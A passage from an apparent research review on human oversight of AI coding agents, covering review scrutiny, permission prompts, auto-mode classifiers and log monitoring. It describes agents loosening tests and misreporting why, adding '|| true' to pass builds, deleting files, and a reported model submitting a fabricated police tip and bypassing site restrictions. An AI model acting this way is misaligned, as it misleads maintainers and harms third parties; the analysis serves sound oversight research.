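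A more direct test would be to plant known faults in agent-written changes and count how many of them reviewers catch, first when they are new to the agent and again after months of working with it. Several experiments from 2026 do part of this, but none follows reviewers long enough to show whether a habit forms.

The closest study is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). Its 385 participants had to accept or reject a suggested revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the label named a human or an AI as the source made no detectable difference.

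This suggests that merely knowing an AI wrote the code doesn't make people careless. It also raises a possible explanation other than habit or trust. If agents make a project's code more complex, reviewers may try as hard as before but catch fewer faults because the code is harder to judge.

People may even be more careful with AI-written code at first. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 64.9% had less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. Self-reported standards aren't strong evidence, but an eye-tracking experiment points the same way. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) asked 32 practitioners to review human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as generated by a language model. Participants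 looked at the same passages for longer when they had the label, by up to 60% for more complex code. The researchers planted faults in the files but deliberately didn't score how many each person found, so it's unclear whether the extra looking helped.

Two other sources have numbers that are easy to mistake for detection rates. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) inserted bugs into AI-generated code for 917 programming students, but the students saw which tests had failed, so the study measures how well they repaired faults they had been told about. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives a human catch rate of 50%, but that figure comes from how the researchers built their benchmark and doesn't measure how well people review.

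A better experiment would randomly give some reviewers a reliable agent and others an unreliable one, and plant the same faults in both agents' changes. If catch rates fell over the months only among reviewers with the reliable agent, those reviewers would be relaxing in response to evidence, which is what justified trust means. If catch rates fell equally in both groups, habituation would be the better explanation. Randomly varying the number of changes each person had to review would show how much of the decline comes from workload.

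The experiment wouldn't need many planted faults. With about 40 early on and 40 later, researchers would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 30%, if each catch is independent. The harder problem is that planted faults make the agent less reliable. In the earlier example, careful reading is worthwhile once about 4.6% of changes are faulty. Planting 40 faults in 1,000 changes would raise the rate from 4% to 8%, giving reviewers who noticed good reason to read carefully again. Planting one fault in every 200 changes would keep the rate at 4.5%, but 40 faults would then take 8,000 changes. At 200 changes a month, one team would need more than three years, so researchers would have to recruit many teams.

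## Which parts of an agent's change get the least human scrutiny?

A reviewer short of time has to choose which parts of an agent's change to read. The fourth prediction was that people scrutinize tests, workflow files and dependency lists least relative to their importance. Review coverage can't test this, because it counts each review once, no matter how many files the reviewer opened.

Most of the evidence on agents comes from the popular projects in the AIDev dataset. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one repository supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 pull requests, and that 22 repositories supplied half. A pooled merge rate or median delay may therefore mostly reflect the habits of a few maintainers.

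### Why projects merge or reject agents' changes

Several studies compare how often projects merge changes to different kinds of files. Projects reject changes for many reasons besides faults found in close review, so a low merge rate is not necessarily a sign of scrutiny. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests by agents. Only 35.7% of the rejections followed a visible failure by the agent, such as a failing test. Another 31.2% had to do with how the project was run, such as when a change duplicated another or had gone stale. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

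Of the merged changes, 79.1% went in without any visible round of feedback and revision. Reviewers got the agent to revise 7.7% and added their own commits to another 7.7%. These interventions dealt more often with missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions than with what the code was supposed to do.

This is some evidence against the prediction, since the reviewers who stepped in evidently cared about tests and CI. But noticing that a test is missing takes much less attention than judging whether an existing test is good.

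### Production code

A reviewer sees the changed lines of production code and usually the agent's explanation of them. A passing build shows only that the code passes the tests, which may not run all of it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 agent-written pull requests in Java and Python. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines added by merged Java changes but only 27.0% of those added by merged Python changes, according to a summary in *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026). When agents changed both code and tests, their tests raised that share in 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

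In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a more direct study of what it means when a patch (a proposed code change) passes automated tests. Four active maintainers of three Python projects judged 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the patches had passed the automated grader of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score models' fixes for real reported problems.

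The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so their decisions were noisy. METR adjusted for this and still found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the grader. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the grader. Some patches were rejected only for poor style, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

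The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can normally revise a change. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and much stronger models have followed, so the gap may well be smaller now. Still, the study shows that maintainers who read production code closely can find many problems that a passing build misses. It can't show whether they read tests as closely, because METR asked them to ignore the projects' testing requirements.

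### Tests

A passing test shows that the test and the code agree. If the agent wrote both, they may agree on the wrong thing.

Research on mostly human-written changes gives a baseline. When a change contained both test and production files, reviewers in the projects that Sun and colleagues studied left an average of 0.86 comments per test file and 1.54 per production file. Reviewers also tended to comment on production code first, and this depended mainly on how much production code had changed. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, most reviews that didn't cover all the tests before other files started with a production file.

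The order in which files appear matters because reviewers get tired or run out of time. Earlier research cited by Sun and colleagues, including *First Come First Served* (2022), found that a file's position in the review interface can affect how much attention it gets and whether reviewers find its defects. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so a folder called "tests" usually comes after one called "src".

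Agents are giving reviewers more tests to read. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* that the share of agents' pull requests that touched a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests involving agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of agent involvement, in 391 Java projects up to April 2026. For changes of the same size in the same project, the odds of touching test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved.

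It is harder to tell whether reviewers keep up with the tests agents write. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) sorted 19,007 review comments on agents' changes by topic, and only a little over 5% concerned testing. Tests make up far more of the code than that. In the pull requests with tests that Haque and colleagues studied, the median was 0.42 to 0.87 lines of test changes for each line of other changes, depending on the agent.

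These comments were sorted by topic, though, not by file. A complaint about a badly named variable in a test probably counts as style, while a request for a missing test counts as testing even if the reviewer never opened a test file. Agarwal and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that some projects skipped review far more often when agents changed tests than when agents fixed bugs.

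Merge rates are only weak evidence that people scrutinize tests less than other code. Based on the counts in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, projects merged 87% of the pull requests that changed only tests, 77% of those that changed only other code and 62% of those that changed both. But people may accept a change that only adds tests because it can do little harm, and the mixed changes were probably larger, which could also explain their lower merge rate. Haque and colleagues found similar merge rates with and without tests for every agent except Devin, whose changes were merged less often when they included tests.

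### How a loosened test turns everything green

Suppose the photo-gallery program has a test that exports an album of 13 photos and checks that the PDF contains exactly 13. The maintainer asks an agent to put two photos on each page. The agent's new code drops the last photo when an album has an odd number of them, so the test finds only 12 and the build fails.

The agent changes the test to require "at least one" photo instead of repairing the export code, and says it updated the test for the new layout.

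| Signal | Before the edit to the test | After | Why the signal misses the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Red | Green | The test now accepts 12 photos |
| Number of tests | 200 | 200 | The agent kept the test |
| Test coverage | 80% | 80% | The test still runs the same export code |
| Tests that check a result | 200 | 200 | A weak check counts as much as a strict one |

The reviewer sees 150 lines of new layout code and, near the end, one changed line in a test file. The explanation is plausible because a new layout often requires new tests. If the old test had checked for 13 pages, changing it would have been right. To spot the problem, the reviewer has to ask why a new layout would change the number of photos.

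The reviewer may not know that a test failed. If the agent ran the tests before opening the pull request, CI never recorded the failure. Running the original test on the new code would reveal the fault, but CI runs the pull request's version of the test.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that some agents get a build to pass by removing tests or marking them as skipped, but it doesn't estimate how often. Human developers also remove tests. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed.

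Milanese and colleagues found that changes involving agents were less likely than other changes of the same size to delete tests (odds ratios of 0.51 to 0.77, depending on the kind of change) or modify them (0.70 to 0.76), and more likely to add new ones. This is fairly reassuring about test deletion, but the figures cover only merged changes, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst changes.

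Nobody has yet shown how often agents loosen tests, or whether they do it more than people. When changes involving agents modified a test, they were more likely to add an assertion, the line that checks a result (odds ratio 1.31). This doesn't establish that the tests became stricter, because the study counts an edited assertion as one removal and one addition. Replacing "exactly 13" with "at least one" would therefore count as adding an assertion, even though it loosens the test.

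A test can also become useless without anyone editing it. Milanese and colleagues describe a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents relied on test failures to find what to fix. A reviewer who relies on passing builds would miss the same tests.

### Workflow and build files

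An edit to a workflow file can be even shorter than one that loosens a test. Adding "|| true" after the command that runs the tests makes that step count as successful even if every test fails. The build then passes because the agent changed the check, so a green mark means only that the new workflow ran to the end.

Agents don't often edit CI configuration files. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 711,923 file changes by agents, of which about 1.1% were to CI configuration. About 7% of the pull requests changed at least one CI configuration file. The paper's summary gives the share of changes as 3.25%, but that figure covers every file in YAML, a common format for settings, and only about a third of those files configured CI. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found no conclusive evidence that AI coding tools had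 changed how often workflow files are edited.

Projects merged 67.8% of the agents' pull requests that changed CI configuration and 71.8% of those that didn't. Ghaleb suggests that reviewers may scrutinize CI changes slightly more, but the pattern differs greatly by agent. Projects merged Copilot's and Devin's CI changes more often than their other changes (58.7% compared with 40.9% for Copilot), but merged OpenAI Codex's less often (77.0% compared with 82.9%). The small overall gap may partly reflect which agents edit CI files.

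Builds succeeded about equally often with and without CI changes (75.6% and 74.9%), and Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. This doesn't follow, because an edit that switches off a failing test also makes the build succeed. A better study would check whether the new workflow still ran everything the old one did.

It's also unclear whether reviewers overlook these files. About 2.5% of the comments in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* were about builds, configuration and scripts, which isn't obviously low for files that agents seldom change. GitHub Actions workflows are in the ".github" folder, which comes near the top of an alphabetical list, so their position shouldn't hide them, though reviewers who see a line may not understand what it does.

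### Dependency lists

When an agent adds a PDF library, the reviewer sees the library's name and perhaps a version number. Passing tests can't show that the version has no known security holes or that the project needed the library.

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, checked whether agents and people chose dependency versions with vulnerabilities that were publicly known when they opened the pull request.

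| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Vulnerable choices for which a safe version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as people did. Their mistakes also took more work to correct, because more of them needed a major upgrade, which often requires changes to the project's own code. Agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

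The last comparison is less fair than the others. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents may have had different tasks. People may have fixed more because maintainers kept the security upgrades for themselves. Human-written pull requests also averaged almost ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for agents, so a few very large updates could have affected the human figures.

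It isn't clear how often agents add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found 2,128 new dependencies, in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests. Singla and colleagues classified 45% of agents' 53,277 dependency changes as additions, which is about 24,000. Their wider coverage of programming languages can hardly explain a gap this large. Twist and Zhang found additions in just 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, surprisingly few for languages whose developers use so many small libraries, so their method probably missed some.

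In their data, projects merged 57.4% of the pull requests that added new dependencies, compared with 72.5% of all pull requests. This gives no sign that people accept new libraries without scrutiny, although the overall rate is high partly because Go projects merged most changes and rarely received new dependencies. Three quarters of the new dependencies specified a version, which makes the choice easier to check but doesn't make it safe.

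Checking libraries for known vulnerabilities is a poor use of human attention, because a program can compare a library's version with a public list of vulnerable versions in seconds. A maintainer is more useful for deciding whether a photo gallery should rely on a new library for something the gallery can already do.

### Code that the change should have used

A pull request shows the lines that an agent changed and a few lines around them, but not similar code elsewhere in the project. For example, an agent might write a function for resizing photos when the project already has one in another folder. All the tests can still pass. The problem appears later, when somebody fixes a rotation bug in one copy and leaves it in the other.

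*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (October 2026) measured how often reviewers look past the changed lines. It searched 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories for names of existing files, functions and other items outside the change. Such a name appeared in 6.5% of comments. As a check for chance matches, it looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, and only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched.

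The true share is probably higher than the measured 6.5%, because the program missed many references. In a validation sample of comments on agents' changes, about 82% of the references the program found were real, and it found about 59% of all real references. Adjusting for both errors gives a share of roughly 9% (6.5% × 0.82 ÷ 0.59).

Reviewers mentioned code outside the change more often in larger repositories, at least up to a moderate size. The study found a similar pattern for human-written changes, with no robust difference between the two. Reviewers therefore don't seem to neglect surrounding code more when an agent wrote the change. But if agents miss existing code more often than people do, the same amount of checking will let more duplicates through.

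There's some evidence that reviewers miss duplicated code. The same paper summarises a study by Huang and colleagues of one Python project, in which agents often overlooked chances to reuse existing code. Reviewers still responded more neutrally or positively to the agents' changes than to people's. GitHub advises reviewers to search the repository whenever an agent adds a new helper function. To write a comment like "use the existing resize function", a reviewer needs either to do that search or to remember the project well, so a new maintainer will have trouble writing one.

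### Do reviewers read more closely when security is at stake?

The prediction is about scrutiny relative to importance, so it matters whether reviewers scrutinize a change more when a mistake would do serious harm. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents, including fixes for security holes and new login features. Projects merged 61.5% of those that had been decided, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The security-related pull requests took a median of 3.92 hours to decide, compared with 0.11 hours for the others, and drew an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0.

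Siddiq and colleagues attribute the lower merge rate and slower decisions for security changes to heightened scrutiny, but much of the difference comes from size. They grouped pull requests by the length of their descriptions. Among those with short and medium descriptions, projects merged security changes about as often as others. Among those with long descriptions, projects merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others, and the median time to a decision was 16.5 hours for security changes and 5.7 hours for the rest. Reviewers may be more careful with large security changes, though some of the extra time could be waiting.

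The comment counts are even less convincing, because they don't show that reviewers wrote more per line about security changes. Security changes averaged 5,301 changed lines and the others 1,556, so security changes received about 0.5 comments per thousand lines and the others about 0.6. A few huge changes can distort such averages.

Changes to security settings and compliance rules had the shortest median time to a decision of any type, at 0.86 hours, compared with 9.95 hours for new security features. This could mean people look at settings less carefully. It could also reflect the influence of Codex, whose pull requests usually closed within minutes and which did a larger share of its security work on settings than any other agent. Most of these changes were decided quickly, but some waited for weeks, and their average time was the longest of any type, at 127 hours.

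### Does the prediction hold?

The prediction holds best for tests. Before agents arrived, reviewers commented less on tests than on production code, and projects that skipped some reviews left agents' test changes unreviewed far more often than agents' bug fixes. No study has yet compared comments on test files and production files within the same agent-written changes, so it's unclear whether agents have made this neglect worse.

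People may scrutinize workflow files and dependency lists less, but this is still only an expectation. One line in either can do serious harm and still pass every test, but the merge rates don't suggest that people accept these changes more readily than others. The quick decisions on security settings are weak evidence of neglect. Existing code outside the change may be more likely to escape scrutiny than workflow files or dependency lists, because the reviewer has to go looking for it.

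A team with time for only one extra check should probably read agents' edits to existing tests. A scanner can find a vulnerable library later, but a loosened test keeps passing and checks every later change to the same code less strictly.

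## What happens to oversight while an agent is running?

Dependency bots and review bots worked through pull requests, so a maintainer could read those to see what the bots had done. A coding agent does most of its work before it opens a pull request. Suppose the maintainer of the photo-gallery program runs an agent on his own computer and asks it to add PDF export. Over twenty minutes, the agent reads forty files, downloads a library, runs the tests a dozen times, and deletes a folder of sample albums that it assumes are no longer needed. If the folder held his only copy of those photos, he can't prevent the loss by reviewing the pull request afterward.

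He could have caught the deletion if the agent had needed his approval for each action. He could also approve whole classes of action in advance, such as running tests, so that the agent asks only about the rest. Or he could let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, but he has to be watching, and a deletion takes less than a second. If he only reads the log afterwards, he can find out what happened to the photos but can't get them back.

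The fifth prediction was that people stop reading prompts and alerts that come too often. Oversight that requires a person to approve each action is the most vulnerable to this.

### Permission prompts and dependency notices

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic doesn't say in either post whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users and prompts, so the difference may not be a trend.

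No one knows how often a refusal would be warranted. Cursor, a rival product, provides a rough guide. It checks some of its agent's actions with a classifier (here, a language model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky). Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that only a small share of actions need its review. Most mistakes also appear to be reversible. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

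| | Dependabot's pull requests | An agent's permission prompts |
|---|---|---|
| How many arrive | A median of 204 per project in under two years | Dozens or hundreds a day for one developer |
| How many people accept | About 70% | 93% to 97% |
| How often a refusal is warranted | 4 of the 22 updates that Hejderup and Gousios reviewed were unsafe | Unknown, but probably rarely |
| What a wrong approval costs | Usually a revert, but a malicious release can steal passwords | Usually little, but the action takes effect at once and may be permanent |
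| What happens if nobody answers | The project keeps the old version | The agent waits |

A prompt takes much less time to read than a library update. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. Finding the dangerous one then takes 2.8 hours, which is worthwhile if wrongly approving it would do more harm than losing that time. Wiping a customer database would do far more harm, but overwriting a file that the maintainer can restore in a minute would do less. When both kinds of action produce the same prompt, people have little reason to read the prompts for harmless actions, and they get into the habit of not reading.

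Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click reflexively. The number alone doesn't show this, because someone who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.9% of them in this example. A better test is to show people a prompt they should refuse.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals are enough to fill in the overlap:

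| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This result supports the prediction, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

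The low overall rate probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own projects, since the testers had no files to lose. Anthropic also published the study to justify a new default setting. But even the early figure is low, and repetition can't explain much of that. Most of the testers either weren't reading the prompts or didn't recognise the danger.

### Approving in advance

Many users have turned off at least some permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules are broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts.

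Automatic approval rules remove more oversight than carelessly approving prompts does. A bored user might still notice an alarming prompt, but a rule approves any action that matches it, even months after it was written. Continuous integration (CI) had the same weakness when maintainers configured it to ignore certain failures.

Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that the product asks for approval by default, so some users may have needed time to find the setting they wanted. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by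 publication had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

Approving classes of action can be sensible if the classes are based on how much harm the actions could do. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because developers can review and undo the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Cursor's version also returns blocks to the agent first, and it interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Cursor has made its version the default for new users, and Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team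 plans in August 2026.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, if it checked 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous, it would block about four harmless actions and an average of 1.7 dangerous ones. Roughly 30% of its blocks would be justified, so a person who saw only the blocked actions would have good reason to read each one. If the user had to approve all 1,000 actions by hand, only 0.2% of the prompts would deserve a refusal.

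The weakness is that no prompt appears when the classifier allows a dangerous action. Anthropic says that in the cases it missed, the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The company calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

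Auto mode also did better in real use, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Developers may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would produce a gap in the same direction.

### Do interruptions make up for it?

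In the February study, more experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users may be actively monitoring the agent and stepping in when it matters, rather than giving up oversight.

That is plausible, but experienced users may interrupt more per turn only because their turns are longer. If they give the agent bigger jobs and their turns last 1.8 times as long, they interrupt no more often per minute than beginners do. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain some of the rise.

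Users can also stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but not if they approve prompts automatically. Suppose a beginner gets two prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them. He then refuses at least one in about 6% of turns, and counting his interruptions, he stops the agent in up to 11%. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts in 9% of turns stops the agent slightly less often, even though her interruption rate is nearly twice as high.

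People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing something dangerous was not among the five most common reasons.

More interruptions and fewer approvals therefore look like better-targeted oversight of whether the agent is doing the right task. In the photo folder case, they mean less oversight, because the maintainer could stop the deletion only by noticing it before it happened. Interruptions work best against slow mistakes, such as spending twenty minutes building the wrong feature.

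Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. These questions direct people's attention to the points where the agent is unsure, but they don't help when it is confident and wrong, such as when it mistakes a folder of photos for rubbish.

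### What developers say they watch

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents and found little of the active monitoring that Anthropic infers. Participants described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the task, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One participant found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and instead stopped it and started again with a better prompt.

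The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. Participants mostly gave agents small tasks, which finish quickly and leave little to watch. People who now leave agents running for hours may behave differently, though they are unlikely to watch the screen for longer.

The developers put much of their effort into the plan. They discussed the design with the agent, divided the work into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. Claude Code's figures are consistent with this: users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission requests. The two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance, because people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. But users are unlikely to reject 39% of plans without reading them. This attention to plans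 is also some evidence against the sixth prediction, that freed attention does not move to design by itself, although these developers may have planned just as carefully before they had agents.

Developers risk treating a good plan as a substitute for checking the work. Several participants judged the result by the plan, as if the agent must have followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's own summary. But participants checked more closely when the stakes were higher. A developer working on a larger system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

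*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents about when they wanted to be consulted. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. With so few respondents, the true share who prefer milestones could be from about a third to 70%. The respondents' most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). A milestone check-in could help with both because it gives the developer a finished piece of work to study, but it would not catch a destructive command that the agent runs between milestones.

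In response, the researchers built Hedwig, an agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask. It approves some actions silently, lists others in a short summary, and stops to let the developer decide on the rest. In a test with a simulated cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times during 11 file changes and covered all four changes that needed a check-in, as judged by a language model. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about two of the four. With a simulated permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times when no check-in was needed.

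Learning from approvals is risky if people give them without reading. In that test, Hedwig inferred from an approval rate of 90% or more that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so Hedwig would infer that a typical user wants fewer check-ins, whether or not they read what they approved.

### A false tip in the log

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test with nobody approving its actions. It was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a made-up tip, writing as someone who might have seen a suspect.

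Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this on 9 October, along with cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

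The test did have limits set in advance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was told not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Whoever wrote the instructions presumably didn't anticipate a homicide tip form. Judging that one submission when asked to approve it would have been much easier than foreseeing it.

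The log recorded the submission, but Anthropic found it only on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the submission, and the police heard nine days later. They called the delay "unacceptable", PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) reports. The spam filter, not the log, kept the tip from reaching a detective, who could have spent almost twelve weeks on a witness who didn't exist.

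Reading logs sooner is difficult because there are so many. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that missed a January 2026 incident, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first automated pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person would need about 77 working years to read those 9.2 million at one minute each. People can read only the small fraction that software selects for them, so an action the software doesn't recognise as a problem may stay in the log unread.

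Anthropic has also moved some of this checking so that it happens as the agent acts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than a later search, but it might not have caught the false tip, because that test gave the model web access on purpose. Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by the time it disclosed the tip, and said it would keep access off until it confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

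## Can automated reviewers and new rules make up for missing human attention?

Maintainers who can't read everything their agents write can let software review it, or they can make rules about what reaches them and who has to explain it. Dependabot's users did both when they merged updates that passed tests and capped the number of open pull requests. Automated reviewers can do much more than a test suite, so some researchers now argue that people should stop reviewing most code.

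### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human review is redundant for most changes and that agents should replace it. Earlier research sums up the goals of review as finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Monperrus claims that agents serve all these goals at least as well as people do, and at lower cost. In his account, a person reads the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, the tests, the history of each function and the documentation, then write a fix and run it, at any hour. He adds that people were never very good at finding deep bugs, and that an agent's explanations on demand spread knowledge more reliably than "the incidental commentary of a busy colleague".

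The strongest part of the paper is Monperrus's argument against the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people must approve it. Agents' code tends to look plausible and consistent, so its errors are hard to see on a screen. People approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Review then gives the team the appearance of assurance, while the queue uses up the time the agents saved. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review. That time stays the same as agents improve, while the number of defects that only a person would catch falls. Monperrus thinks the time spent already outweighs the benefit for most routine changes.

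He would keep human review for architecture decisions with long-lived consequences, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. For other changes, a person would read a summary of what the agents agreed on and step in when the agents were unsure or the change crossed a risk threshold. He answers the objection that design needs human judgement by arguing that reviewers seldom discuss design in pull requests, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are a better place for it.

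Much of this fits the evidence. Silent approvals did grow at the company He and colleagues studied, and automated review there has already overtaken human review. But weak human review doesn't show that agent review works. Most of Monperrus's evidence that agents are capable is about writing code, such as agents resolving more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench. For reviewing, he relies partly on a model from 2022. He also leaves the comparison of agents with human reviewers to future research, and concedes that without a proper benchmark, "claims about agent superiority or inferiority rest on proxy evidence". His escalation rule fails when an agent is confident but wrong, because the agent never calls for a person.

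### How many faults do automated reviewers catch?

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared agents' pull requests in the AIDev data by who had commented on specific lines. They included only pull requests where the reviews containing those comments had no formal approval or request for changes.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
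|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only review bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The table doesn't support their conclusion that review agents can't replace people, because merge rates don't measure how many faults a reviewer catches. A reviewer that found every fault might well lower the merge rate. Bots also comment on abandoned pull requests as readily as on promising ones, whereas a person who comments has usually decided that the change is worth some time. That difference alone could produce the gap in merge rates.

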